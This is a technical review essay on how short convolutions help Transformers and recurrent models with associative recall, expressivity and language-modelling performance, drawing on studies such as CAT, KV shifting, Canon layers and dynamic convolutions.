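The amount of training is a more promising explanation. Aryaman Arora and colleagues trained each model on 100,032 sequences 16 times, with one query per sequence, so it learned from about 1.6 million answers. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained on 100,000 sequences 50 times. They don't state the number of pairs in the test without convolution, but ordinary attention's score of 2% in the same comparison suggests 64. With 64 queries per sequence, the model would have learned from 320 million answers, 200 times as many. If recording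 order through decay is hard to learn, the extra training could determine whether a model learns to do it.

There is some independent evidence that a model capable of recall can fail at it because of how it was trained. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) finds that linear-attention models can learn substantial recall when trained on it directly, but ordinary language-model training does not reliably develop it. Training on more answers per sequence does not always solve the problem. In another experiment, Boesch and Wee hid four pairs among distracting tokens, and even models with a convolution stayed at chance. Training on four answers per sequence instead of one produced a good model in one run out of ten, while varying the distance between the pairs and the query during training did so in seven.

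Width and learning rate may matter as well. Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested widths up to 256, and Okpekpe and Orvieto up to 2,048, although Okpekpe and Orvieto do not report the width they used in the test without convolution. Mamba also learns recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, which Okpekpe and Orvieto searched more finely than earlier studies had. Their layers normally include a feed-forward network, while the Mamba that Arora and colleagues tested has none. If the model Okpekpe and Orvieto tested without convolution had one, it could have helped to decode the memory.

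None of these explanations has been tested directly. A good test would train Mamba without a convolution on Okpekpe and Orvieto's data, once with decay and once without. If only the model with decay learned the task, decay would be the substitute for the convolution. Researchers could then restore that model's internal vectors to find where it links the pairs.

The two studies are compatible on one point, because restoring vectors shows what a particular trained model does, while removing a part before training tests whether a model can learn to do without it. A trained Mamba can use its convolution to link keys and values even if another Mamba, trained without one, learns a different way to link them.

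### When the key and the value are not adjacent

All these tests place the value directly after its key, which is the case a short filter handles best. In ordinary language, the number of words between a key and its value can vary. Aryaman Arora and colleagues give the example of a text in which John had chicken and Mary had pork, and the reader must later say who ate the chicken, which requires linking "chicken" to "John".

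The Associative Treecall task was designed to test this. A random grammar generates each sequence by repeatedly replacing a symbol with a string of other symbols, which gives the sequence a tree structure. The last symbol of each string is the "parent" of the rest. After a divider, the model receives one symbol and has to output its parent.

If a grammar turns S into X b a, and X into c d, the result is c d b a. The parent of c is d, which is next to it. The parent of d is a, two places away, because d stands for the whole phrase X and b comes in between. In longer phrases the distance can be much greater, so no fixed delay links every symbol to its parent.

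With 20 symbols and strings of up to five, Mamba matched or beat every other model at every width. Without its convolution it did somewhat worse, but at width 256 it still scored 93.4%, ahead of Based at 92.2% and BaseConv at 89.7%. Removing the convolution also changed how Mamba solved the task. Restoring the vector at the value now brought back most of the lost performance, which means the first layer linked the pair and the second searched for it. This is the two-step method that attention uses, with recurrent layers in place of attention heads.

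The first recurrent layer can carry information across a varying distance because its update depends on the tokens it reads. A short filter cannot do this, so its advantage in ordinary recall comes partly from the test's fixed format.

But Treecall is easier than ordinary recall in other ways, so the 93.4% doesn't show that Mamba could do without convolution in general. Treecall has 20 symbols instead of 8,192. BaseConv, which had barely worked on the ordinary task, did well on it, and one-layer attention, which fails at ordinary recall, was right 75% of the time. All sequences also come from the same grammar, which makes some parents more likely than others, and a model can memorize these odds. Two-layer attention's accuracy fell from 96% to 68% on combinations of symbol and parent that had not occurred in training. Mamba was still better with its convolution than without it, even though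 the filter could not reach many of the pairs.

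## Does convolution extend what Transformers can represent?

One small layer of ordinary attention cannot do associative recall, but the same layer with a short convolution can. Whether convolution therefore lets Transformers compute things they otherwise could not depends on what "could not" means. Li and colleagues come close to claiming that it does when they write that CAT can provably solve the task with one layer, "unlike comparable architectures, such as Mamba or transformer".

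### The argument for "yes"

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To do recall with a single search, a model needs each position to know which token came before it.
2. In one layer of ordinary attention, each key vector and value vector comes from one token and its position, so a small layer cannot supply this.
3. A convolution that delays the sequence by one step does supply it.
4. Therefore convolution adds to what Transformers can represent.

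The premises are sound. The INDEX argument proves the limit on small layers, and Li and colleagues' theorems prove that the delay filter works. But these premises concern one small layer, so they don't establish a conclusion about Transformers in general, which have many layers.

### What "cannot" could mean

At least six different claims could stand behind the statement that ordinary attention cannot do recall.

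| Claim about ordinary attention | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| No number of layers is enough | No. Two are enough. |
| One layer is never enough | No. For texts up to a fixed length, one layer with enough heads can do it. |
| One small layer is not enough | Yes. The required size grows with the length of the text. |
| No number of layers is enough without information about position | Yes, if the model has no causal mask either. |
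| Training does not find a solution | Yes for one layer, in the experiments so far. Two layers often learn the task. |
| Accuracy falls on texts longer than those in training | Often, depending on how the model encodes position. |

With convolution, one small layer is sufficient for associative recall, even without a mask or a positional encoding. Convolution therefore extends what a model can represent at a given depth or with given positional information. The gains in training and at longer lengths don't show this, because they could exist even if models with and without convolution could represent exactly the same functions.

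### Attention heads can act as a filter

The main objection to the argument is that attention can do the convolution's job itself. Suppose a head ignores what the tokens are, and its scores depend only on distance, with a learned score $b_t$ for the token $t$ places back. Its weights are then the same in every text:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{b_t}}{\sum_s e^{b_s}}.$$

This is a convolution filter whose weights are positive and add up to 1. Attention can reproduce any other filter with positive weights $F_t$ if $b_t = \ln F_t$ and the value matrix multiplies the result by the sum of those weights. A very low score approximates a weight of zero. Negative weights require a second head with a minus sign in its value matrix. For the filter $[1\;\;{-0.5}\;\;0.25]$, one head puts 80% of its weight on the current token and 20% on the token two places back, and scales the result by 1.25. The other attends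 only to the previous token and scales by −0.5. Two heads are therefore enough for a filter of any length, if it applies the same weights to every coordinate of the vectors.

Many convolutions, including the one in BaseConv, have separate weights for each coordinate. Attention can reproduce them with one head per offset, so a filter of width $W$ takes $W$ heads. The head for offset $t$ copies the vector from $t$ places back, and its value matrix multiplies each coordinate by the filter's weight for that coordinate at offset $t$.

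Jelassi and colleagues use a different construction in their two-layer Transformer for copying text. They give each head a hard distance limit, so that it sees only the last $t$ tokens, and set all its scores to zero. The head then outputs the plain average of those tokens, $h_t$. The difference between two such averages, suitably scaled, isolates a single token:

$$x_{i-t} = (t+1)\,h_{t+1} - t\,h_t.$$

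For the tokens 5, 7 and 2, the windows that end at the 2 have averages of $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 4.5$ and $h_3 = 4.67$. The previous token is $2 \times 4.5 - 2 = 7$, and the one before it is $3 \times 4.67 - 2 \times 4.5 = 5$. Substituting this into the formula for a convolution gives any filter of width $W$ as a combination of $W$ averages:

$$y_i = \sum_{t=1}^{W} t\,(F_{t-1} - F_t)\,h_t, \qquad \text{with } F_W = 0.$$

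All these constructions are slightly inaccurate at the start of a text, because a convolution treats missing tokens as zero while an attention head still spreads its full weight over the tokens that exist. Jelassi and colleagues correct this with a start marker and a feed-forward network that detects the marker.

An attention layer placed before another can thus do what the convolution did. The first layer writes shifted copies of each vector into spare coordinates. Each head in the second layer can combine these copies through its own key, query and value matrices, so one set of copies is enough for all the filters in the layer. An ordinary Transformer with at most $2L$ layers can therefore match, exactly or as closely as desired, a Transformer with $L$ layers and a short convolution in each. Li and colleagues note that their short convolution is related to Jelassi and colleagues' construction.

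### What the substitute costs

The attention version needs far more weights. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, a filter of width 4 with separate weights for each coordinate has 4,096 weights. To replace any such filter, attention has to keep three shifted copies beside the original, which takes vectors of 4,096 numbers. A single square matrix of that width has nearly 17 million weights. Recall needs only one shifted copy, so doubling the width is enough.

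Precision is another cost. A previous-token head has to pick out position $i-1$ from all the others, and Yang and colleagues list several ways to do this. With a separate coordinate for every position, the width grows with the length of the text. With position vectors that are nearly at right angles, it grows only with the logarithm of the length. A third method needs just a few coordinates, which contain the position $j$ and its square. The score is

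$$2(i-1)j - j^2 = (i-1)^2 - \big(j-(i-1)\big)^2,$$

which is highest at $j = i-1$ and at least 1 lower everywhere else. But for a text of a million tokens, the squares reach a trillion, and storing them exactly takes about 40 bits.

Softmax also leaves a little weight on the wrong positions. Yang and colleagues show how to remove the resulting error when the copied vectors contain only zeros and ones. If the right position's attention score exceeds every other score by $\ln(8T)$ in a text of $T$ tokens, each copied number is off by at most 1/4, and a feed-forward network can round it back. Jelassi and colleagues' windows avoid the problem because a head puts no weight on tokens outside its window. Their construction works with a number of bits that grows only as $\log\log T$.

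A normal language model can meet these requirements and carry out the previous-token step. They are still a strong practical reason to use the convolution, which does the same job with a handful of weights and doesn't have to learn anything about position. But that is an advantage in efficiency, and the argument for "yes" was about what Transformers can represent.

Windowed heads can also match convolution's advantage in length generalization. Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer Transformers with 16 heads per layer to copy strings of up to 50 tokens. Some heads had windows, and the rest had no information about position. These models copied strings much longer than any in training, and even longer than the 420-token context into which the training examples were packed. The best version had six windowed heads, with windows of one to six tokens. These windows cover the current token and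 the five before it, which is enough to look up a five-token cue. The model's accuracy was close to that of a perfect lookup with five-token cues. Good length generalization therefore depends on a suitable way to represent nearby positions, and convolution is one of several.

### Circuits of constant depth

Complexity theory offers a more general way to compare architectures. The class TC$^0$ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. Constant depth means that the longest chain of gates stays the same length however long the input is. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority, which is 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and each may have any number of inputs. Most researchers in the field believe that some fairly simple problems lie outside TC$^0$, such as reporting the order of five objects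 after a long series of swaps.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that Transformers of fixed depth lie within TC$^0$ if the precision of their numbers grows only logarithmically with text length (cited in Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye). This is because attention consists of sums and products over all positions at once, and majority gates can add many numbers in constant depth. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, has a corresponding theorem for state space models that apply the same update to every token, including the early model S4. Such a model is a long convolution whose filter weights come from powers of a single matrix, and circuits in TC$^0$ can compute those powers.

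A short convolution is even easier, since it needs only a few multiplications and one sum per coordinate. Adding one to every layer of a Transformer makes the corresponding circuit deeper by a constant factor, so the model can still solve only problems in TC$^0$.

Recall could not have revealed such a difference anyway, because it is one of the easiest problems in TC$^0$. A circuit without majority gates can compare the last token with every earlier token in parallel, keep the token after each match, zero out the rest, and combine the results with OR gates.

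This comparison is coarse. Transformers with one layer and with a hundred layers both lie within TC$^0$, so membership in the class cannot show whether convolution reduces the number of layers needed by one. Two architectures in the same class can also differ in which problems they solve, and the direct simulation with attention heads is better evidence of whether they do. The bound covers only a single pass through the network, and a model that writes out intermediate steps can go beyond it.

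### When nothing marks position

Convolution adds something that attention alone cannot in one setting, where the model has no mask or positional encoding. Attention then ignores order, so at any depth and width it gives the same output at the last B for A 4 B 3 B and A 3 B 4 B, although the right answers are 3 and 4 respectively. A delay filter gives the value after the first B a different key vector in each sequence, so one layer can answer correctly.

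The inference from recall to representational power is valid in this setting, but the setting does not describe standard language models, which have a causal mask and usually a positional encoding. In principle, the mask alone is enough for recall. A first layer can use a start marker to compute $1/i$ at position $i$, and Yang and colleagues describe how a second layer could use this number to find the previous position. The query vector contains $1 - 1/i$ and $1/i$, which point in the direction of $(i-1,\,1)$. The key vector at position $j$ contains 1 and $1/j$, which point in the direction of $(j,\,1)$. After the model rescales the vectors to the same length, the best match is $j = i-1$. A third layer can then do the search.

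However, the directions of neighbouring positions soon become almost identical. Around position 1,000, the right position scores only about two trillionths higher than its neighbour, a difference too small to register in ordinary 32-bit numbers. This construction therefore proves that a model with a mask but no positional encoding can represent recall if its precision is far higher than any real model's. With a convolution, the model needs two fewer layers than in this construction and works at normal precision, so convolution helps it much more than it helps a model with a good positional encoding.

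### Cues of several tokens

A single CAT layer with almost any filter of length $N$ can match a cue of $N$ tokens, while early constructions for ordinary attention needed more heads or more layers as $N$ grew. The saving might therefore seem to grow with the length of the cue.

*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which each symbol depends on the $N$ symbols before it, according to random rules that change with every sequence. (This is not the Rajaraman who worked on head complexity.) The best strategy is to find every earlier occurrence of the last $N$ symbols and predict from what followed. N-gram recall is the case with exactly one earlier occurrence.

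The simplest solution has two layers. The first uses $N$ heads to copy the $N$ previous tokens into separate coordinates, and the second searches. With one head per layer and no feed-forward networks, a model can instead use each layer to double the number of tokens that each position has information about. The first layer combines neighbouring tokens, the second combines pairs of tokens two places apart, and so on, until each position has information about its last $N$ tokens. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues give the total as $\lceil\log_2(N+1)\rceil$ layers. This formula gives one layer for $N = 1$, but their construction for that case has two, so the formula probably leaves out the final search. They also prove that models of this kind need at least $\lceil 1 + \log_2(N-2)\rceil$ layers when $N$ is 3 or more, under an assumption about the learned attention patterns.

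This growth does not occur in a standard Transformer. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues prove that three layers with one head each are enough for every $N$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), by Ekbote and colleagues, reduces the number of layers to two, still with one head each.

| Model | Heads | Layers | Layers when $N = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | $N$ in the first layer, 1 in the second | 2 | 2 |
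| Attention only | 1 per layer | $\lceil\log_2(N+1)\rceil + 1$ | 5 |
| Attention, feed-forward networks and normalization | 1 per layer | 2 | 2 |
| CAT with normalization | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These constructions need so few heads because they use a head as a short filter. A head attends to the last $N$ tokens with weights proportional to $1, 3, 9, \dots$, with the largest weight on the oldest token. The result is a signature of the cue, like the one in CAT's solution. In a simpler version of Ekbote and colleagues' construction, the first layer has two heads. The first computes the signature of the tokens up to and including the current one, and the second computes the signature of the tokens before it. The second layer looks for a position where the second head's signature equals the first head's signature at the final position.

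The search also needs layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each token's vector. Suppose the cue is "b a", with the signature $a + 3b$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors of length 1 at right angles. The signature's dot product with itself is 10, but with the signature of "b b", which is $4b$, it is 12, so the search would pick the wrong place. After rescaling to length 1, the right place scores 1 and the wrong one 0.95. CAT's theorem for longer cues relies on the same rescaling. The fair comparison is therefore with the standard Transformer, against which the convolution saves one layer at every cue length.

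Using one head for a long cue requires more numerical precision. Ekbote and colleagues' construction needs a number of bits that grows with $N$ and with the logarithm of the text length. For example, the cues "c c c c" and "c c c b" differ only in the newest token, which has the smallest weight, so their rescaled signatures have a dot product of 0.9997. To put 99% of its attention on the right place among 1,024, the model has to multiply its scores by about 35,000. For cues of eight tokens that differ only at the end, the factor is about 250 million. With a separate head for each offset, a factor of about 11.5 is enough, because every wrong token lowers the score by a full unit. A convolution with the same weights as the single head would need the same large factors, because it compresses the cue in the same way.

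This line of work also shows that a failure in training can easily look like a limit on representation. Earlier experiments had suggested that a two-layer model needs a number of heads proportional to $N$, and one group reported that models with a single head could not learn the task beyond $N = 1$. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues trained for longer. Their two-layer models with one head per layer learned the task up to $N = 4$, and their three-layer models up to $N = 8$, the largest value they tried. A year later, a proof showed that two layers with one head each are enough for any $N$.

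### Several hops

The reduction in layers is also small when a task chains several recalls. In an ordinary Transformer, the first layer gives each position its previous token, and the second finds where one hop from each position leads. Each later layer can double the number of hops. After the second layer, each position stores where its hop leads, so the third layer can look up that destination and retrieve where the next hop leads. The fourth layer does the same with two-hop destinations to reach four hops. For $k$ hops, this takes $2 + \log_2 k$ layers when $k$ is a power of 2. A convolution replaces only the first layer, so 16 hops take five layers instead of six.

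Other algorithms might gain more, for example on tasks that repeatedly need the neighbours of newly found information. But one extra attention layer can replace each convolution, so convolution can at most halve the depth a task needs, as long as the ordinary model may be wider and have more heads. Sanford and colleagues cite a lower bound under which ordinary Transformers of moderate size need a number of layers proportional to $\log k$. The bound rests on a widely used but unproven conjecture that, in parallel computation, telling one long cycle from two shorter ones takes many rounds of communication. If the bound holds, models with short convolutions also need a number of layers proportional to $\log k$, with a constant at least half as large. Xu and colleagues likewise expect their shifted heads to bring only a constant-factor improvement.

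Within a single layer, a shift does not remove the limit on hops either. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye's proof that $k$ heads without a feed-forward network cannot do $k+1$ hops still works if the keys and values have a two-token filter. For two hops, their proof uses four sequences:

| Sequence | After one hop | After two hops |
|---|---|---|
| a 0 b 1 ? a ? | a | 0 |
| a 0 b 1 ? b ? | b | 1 |
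| a 1 b 0 ? a ? | a | 1 |
| a 1 b 0 ? b ? | b | 0 |

The sequences differ only in the order of 0 and 1 and in the letter after the first question mark. A single head fails because each term in its sums depends on at most one of these choices. A two-token filter does not change that, because no pair of neighbouring tokens depends on both. So although a single shifted head can do one hop, which an ordinary head cannot, a second hop still requires another head, another layer or a feed-forward network.

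## Short convolutions in full language models

Two layers of ordinary attention are enough for recall, and full language models have dozens of layers, so the one layer that a short convolution saves might make no difference to them. Short convolutions do improve language modelling in most experiments with larger models, but there is much weaker evidence that they do so by improving recall.

### CAT as a language model

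Li and colleagues added convolutions with filters 21 tokens wide to Pythia, an open Transformer design. They trained models of about 370 million parameters on 15 billion tokens each. The last column of the table shows average accuracy on seven standard tests of language understanding and common sense.

| Model | Positional encoding | Wikitext perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | rotary | 27.41 | 40.5% |
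| CAT | rotary | 26.78 | 40.7% |
| Multi-head CAT | rotary | 25.86 | 42.2% |
| CAT | none | 29.22 | 39.3% |
| Multi-head CAT | none | 27.42 | 41.1% |

With rotary encoding, the basic CAT lowered perplexity by about 2%, and the multi-head version, whose convolution also mixes information between heads, lowered it by about 6%. The LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage and often requires a word from much earlier. The basic CAT did better than Pythia on one version of the test, with a perplexity of 65 against 75, but worse on another, with 39 against 34. The multi-head CAT did better than Pythia on both.

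Li and colleagues report that convolving the keys and queries brought no noticeable benefit on real text, and they suspect that it dilutes the attention scores. This counts against the idea that CAT predicts text better because it recalls better, since one-layer recall depends on the filter on the keys when filters only look back. If the benefit on real text came from convolving the values, it came through a different mechanism.

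### KV shifting with up to 19 billion parameters

Xu and colleagues trained much larger models with their two-token shift of keys and values. The scores in the table are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Parameters | Training tokens so far | Ordinary attention | KV shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 billion | 340 billion | 32.5 | 36.5 |
| 2.9 billion | 420 billion | 34.1 | 36.6 |
| 2.9 billion | 500 billion | 36.5 | 38.6 |
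| 19 billion | 160 billion | 36.4 | 37.7 |
| 19 billion | 180 billion | 36.8 | 37.7 |
| 19 billion | 200 billion | 38.1 | 38.8 |

The smaller shifted model needed 340 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's score at 500 billion. But Xu and colleagues trained each of these models once, on private data, and some of the tests were too hard for the models. More than half of the final gain at 19 billion parameters comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which the ordinary model scored 25.8%, about what guessing would score.

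The training loss is better evidence. It was lower with the shift at every size from 1.5 billion to 19 billion parameters, and at 1.5 billion it was lower with all five random seeds. The shift also made training more stable. At a very high learning rate, the ordinary model diverged in all five runs and the shifted model in none.

Some of the benefit may come from recall. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the shift raised the score of the 2.9-billion-parameter model by 3.6 points with worked examples in the prompt and by 4.0 without them. In a format that measures knowledge more directly, without the multiple-choice layout, the gain was 1.8 points, about half as large. Xu and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format favors the shift because the model can compare the options in its context.

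The model's learned weights suggest that it does not use the shifts for recall. The model has 128 pairs of key and value vectors per token, each pair with its own shift. Xu and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether the current or the previous token had the larger weight.

| | Value mostly from the current token | Value mostly from the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| Key mostly from the current token | 50 | 9 |
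| Key mostly from the previous token | 17 | 52 |

An induction head needs the previous token in its key vector and the current token in its value vector, but only 17 of the 128 heads tend toward this arrangement. With random starting weights, about 32 would, so training roughly halved the number. Recall may still be important, since a model may need only a few induction heads, but most heads learned to use the shift differently. Widening the shift to three or four tokens brought no further improvement.

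### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a series of studies, introduces Canon layers in Part 4.1. A Canon layer adds a short convolution of its input to the input itself:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j}.$$

Each $w_j$ contains a separate weight for every coordinate. The name comes from the musical canon, in which voices repeat a melody at fixed delays. A Transformer layer has four places for one:

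- A, before the attention
- B, on the query, key and value vectors
- C, before the feed-forward network
- D, inside the feed-forward network, before its activation function

The convolution at position B resembles CAT. Those at positions C and D let the feed-forward network, which normally processes each token separately, use information from neighbouring tokens. In a small model, convolutions at all four positions together add less than 0.5% to the parameters.

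Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers on synthetic tasks, using Transformers with 8 or 12 layers for most of them. The tasks don't include associative recall, because small, shallow models solve it too easily for it to reveal much about an architecture. All models had the same limited training, so the results measure how fast a model learns a skill, not whether it could ever learn it.

| Task | What the model has to do | Gain with rotary encoding |
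|---|---|---|
| Depo | follow a chain of links given in the context | 2 to 4 times as many hops |
| Brevo | list everything that an item depends on | about 30% larger networks of dependencies |
| Capo | store facts from invented biographies in its weights | 10% to 15% more capacity |
| Mano | do nested arithmetic without writing down steps | about 30% longer expressions |
| Lano | produce text that follows a nested grammar | a measurable improvement |

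Capo and Mano don't require looking anything up in the context, so better recall can't directly explain the gains on these tasks. The gain on Capo contrasts with Xu and colleagues' small experiment, in which the shift did not help models memorize fixed sequences.

Depo is the task closest to associative recall, since following one link is ordinary recall. In one version, the ordinary Transformer had almost no success with four hops, while the one with Canon layers was right more than half the time with eight. In a harder version, long names made each link 10 to 14 tokens long, more than one four-token filter can cover. The ordinary model failed completely, while the model with Canon layers reached high accuracy at 16 hops.

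### Why reasoning depth improves

A Canon layer can replace the previous-token head, which saves at most one attention layer. Allen-Zhu argues that one layer is too little to explain a two- to four-fold increase in hops, and two further experiments support this. Most of the gain disappeared when only the model's first layer had Canon layers. In some runs, the models with and without Canon learned one-hop questions equally fast, but the Canon model learned deeper questions much faster, so the convolution improved multi-hop reasoning without improving recall.

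Allen-Zhu's explanation is that during training, models learn one hop first, then two, and so on. To learn a further hop, the lower layers must start to keep information that the easier questions did not need, often at earlier tokens. The error signal for this must pass down through the layers and back along the text. Attention can carry it to earlier tokens only after the model has learned which tokens to attend to, but Canon layers provide a direct route to nearby tokens from the start. This explanation fits the results, although the experiments rule out a simple recall explanation more clearly than they establish this one. By Allen-Zhu's account, an ordinary Transformer could reach similar accuracy with unlimited training.

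Canon layers also produced large gains when their filters had fixed random weights. This result is compatible with both recall and general local mixing, and shows only that access to nearby tokens matters more than the exact filter. Although nobody trained these filters to delay the keys, almost any filter puts information about the previous token into the current vector, and the attention matrices can learn to use it. It matters that the filter has different weights for different coordinates, because this makes tokens at different distances distinguishable. Giving every coordinate the same weights, such as 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three previous tokens, could make performance worse.

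### Training without positional encoding

Short convolutions help most when a model has no positional encoding. In Li and colleagues' experiments without positional encoding, plain Pythia diverged, but CAT trained normally, and its multi-head version matched the perplexity of Pythia with rotary encoding.

Such a model can still be trained despite the divergence. Allen-Zhu trained Transformers with 1.3 billion parameters and no positional encoding on 100 billion tokens of real text. They did poorly without Canon layers, but adding the layers made them perform about as well as models with rotary encoding. Canon made a larger difference on the synthetic tasks, where models with no positional encoding scored close to zero without it. With Canon, they were slightly better at multi-hop reasoning than models with both Canon and full rotary encoding, but they remained weaker on the nested grammar,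 which depends more on distances across long texts.

These results suggest that positional encoding works in large part by helping attention find nearby tokens. When a convolution does this instead, the model needs less of the encoding. Allen-Zhu got the best overall results by applying rotary encoding to only a quarter of the dimensions.

Relying less on positional encoding also helps with longer texts. Li and colleagues trained the models on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested them on longer Wikitext passages, after adapting the rotary models to the extra length with standard methods. Pythia became sharply worse, while CAT held up well. Even CAT without positional encoding did better than Pythia on long passages.

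### Canon layers with up to 8 billion parameters

In the 1.3-billion-parameter models with rotary encoding, Allen-Zhu found no clear gain from Canon layers. Scores on some tests varied by 4 points or more between random seeds, enough to hide a modest improvement. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (results 2025, text 2026) therefore used at least ten times as much data. Each pair in the table gives the score without and then with Canon, using the better of two learning rates for each test.

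| Parameters | Tokens | Average of 13 tests | MMLU | Wikitext perplexity | Questions about a given passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 13.67 → 13.17 | 56.6 → 57.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 13.30 → 12.86 | 56.4 → 57.7 |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 11.45 → 11.09 | 58.1 → 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 9.60 → 9.19 | 64.7 → 64.8 |

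In every setting, the worse run with Canon beat the better run without it on the 13-test average. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer training tokens. An early implementation of Canon layers made each training step about 13% slower, which would reduce the time saved to about 20%. In a later test with a 4-billion-parameter model, better code cut the slowdown to 2–3%.

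The Canon models in these runs also used rotary encoding on only a quarter of the dimensions, while the ordinary models used it on all of them. The experiments do not separate the two changes, so some of the gain may come from the change in encoding.

This matters most for the test closest to associative recall. The model is given five people's birth years, separated by unrelated text, and must give the first person's. With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters was 39.8% without Canon and 93.1% with it. The gain may reflect better handling of long prompts rather than better recall, since the ordinary Transformers already scored at least 99.5% with 500 tokens. At 4,000 tokens the whole prompt can exceed the 4,096 tokens used in training, and reduced rotary encoding is known to help beyond the training length.

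The last column of the table avoids this problem because its passages are at most about 2,000 tokens long. At 8 billion parameters, Canon improved the answers by only 0.1 points but raised MMLU, which depends mostly on knowledge stored in the weights, by 1.8 points. If better recall were the main benefit, the answers should have improved more than MMLU.

Part 4.2 also added Canon layers to recurrent models that already had a short convolution in each recurrent layer. Gated DeltaNet had led a simpler recurrent design by 0.4 to 1.1 points on the 13-test average, but with Canon layers the two were within 0.3 points of each other. At 8 billion parameters, both models with Canon layers scored higher than the Transformer with Canon layers, although they were still clearly worse at retrieving the birth years. Local mixing can therefore raise general scores a good deal in models whose recall remains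 weak.

The gains in reasoning depth are still unconfirmed in ordinary language models. Even at 8 billion parameters, no model reliably answered two-hop questions about birth years without writing out the intermediate step, so the test could not distinguish the architectures.

### Filters that change with the text

*Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) uses full rotary encoding in all its Transformers, so its results isolate the effect of the convolution. It compares ordinary fixed filters with dynamic ones, whose weights the model computes from the current token's vector. Its largest model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its feed-forward weights for each token.

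| Parameters | Tokens | No convolution | Fixed, on queries, keys and values | Dynamic, on queries, keys and values | Dynamic, after every linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 15 billion | 19.12 | 18.66 | 18.01 | 17.42 |
| 1.8 billion | 100 billion | 11.71 | 11.50 | 11.24 | 10.95 |
| 6.8 billion (mixture of experts) | 100 billion | 9.86 | 9.74 | 9.58 | not reported |

The figures are perplexities on the text collection used for training. Fixed filters helped at every size, with almost no extra parameters. The extra parameters of the dynamic filters don't explain their advantage, since ordinary models with a wider feed-forward network only reached 18.99 and 11.67. Fixed filters reduced the loss by 0.024, 0.018 and 0.012 in the three rows. The benefit might shrink with size, but the models also differ in design and amount of training. Allen-Zhu saw no such decline in the share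 of tokens saved.

Sieberling and colleagues compared fixed and dynamic filters in one-layer models trained on a version of MQAR in which keys had one, two or three tokens, so one key could be "a b c" and another "b c". A marker after each key gave its length, and the model had to combine that many tokens. Dynamic filters did better than fixed ones at the same width, because the marker could determine how far back the filter looked. On another recall test with keys and values of varying length, accuracy was 30% without convolution, 51% with fixed filters and 73% with dynamic ones.

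Convolution can improve recall, and more flexible convolution can improve it further. But perplexity was lowest with filters after every linear map, including those in the feed-forward network, which suggests that the benefit extends well beyond matching keys.

### How much of the gain could come from recall?

A rough calculation suggests that better recall can explain at most part of the improvement from convolution. In the attention models trained for *Zoology*, AR hits accounted for about 2% of the total loss. At 0.3 billion parameters, adding dynamic filters after every linear map lowered the loss by 3.2%, from 2.95 to 2.86. If AR hits make up a similar share of the loss in this model, predicting all of them perfectly would lower it by only about 2%.

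Fixed filters lowered the loss by about 0.8% at the same model size. For better recall to explain the whole reduction, the filters would have to remove about 40% of the loss on AR hits. That is possible but would be a surprisingly large improvement for a model with many attention layers, which can already do recall. These percentages are approximate because the two sets of models used different training data and AR hits leave out common pairs and paraphrases. A direct test would compare the loss on AR hits and on other tokens in the same model with and without a convolution.

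General local mixing fits the evidence as a whole better than improved recall does. Convolution helps with arithmetic and with facts stored in the weights, and it also helps when added to the feed-forward network. It makes training faster and more stable. Better recall is probably part of the benefit, especially for small models and for keys made of several tokens, but it is unlikely to be the main reason that large Transformers improve.

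### Released models

For several years, short convolutions were common in recurrent layers and rare in attention layers. In June 2026, Sieberling and colleagues wrote that leading open models generally still did not use them, apart from recurrent designs. On July 15, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open-weights model that does use them, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Year | Where the short convolution is |
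|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 2026 | on keys and values, and on the outputs of attention and feed-forward networks |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 2026 | on keys, and on the same outputs |
| Qwen3-Next | 2025 | in the Gated DeltaNet layers |
| Falcon-H1 | 2025 | in the Mamba-2 part of each layer |
| LFM2 | 2025 | in convolution layers that need no linear attention |

Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), five of every six attention layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and the sixth attends to the whole context. Each layer learns how distance should affect its attention scores instead of using rotary encoding. A smaller version with 276 billion parameters has the same architecture. Allen-Zhu gives the exact positions of the convolutions in Inkling and Marin, and points out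 that in both models they are similar to Canon positions A, B and C.

Hugging Face explains that the convolution handles local information, which frees attention and the feed-forward experts for other work. This is the local-mixing explanation, and it does not mention recall. Inkling's developers found convolutions worth including, but the article does not compare the model with a version without them, so we cannot tell from it how much they help.

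Qwen3-Next and Falcon-H1 combine attention with recurrent layers, and their convolutions belong to the recurrent part. Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet, also includes a convolution. Raschka describes a similar arrangement there, in which the convolution mixes nearby tokens and attention retrieves information from further away.

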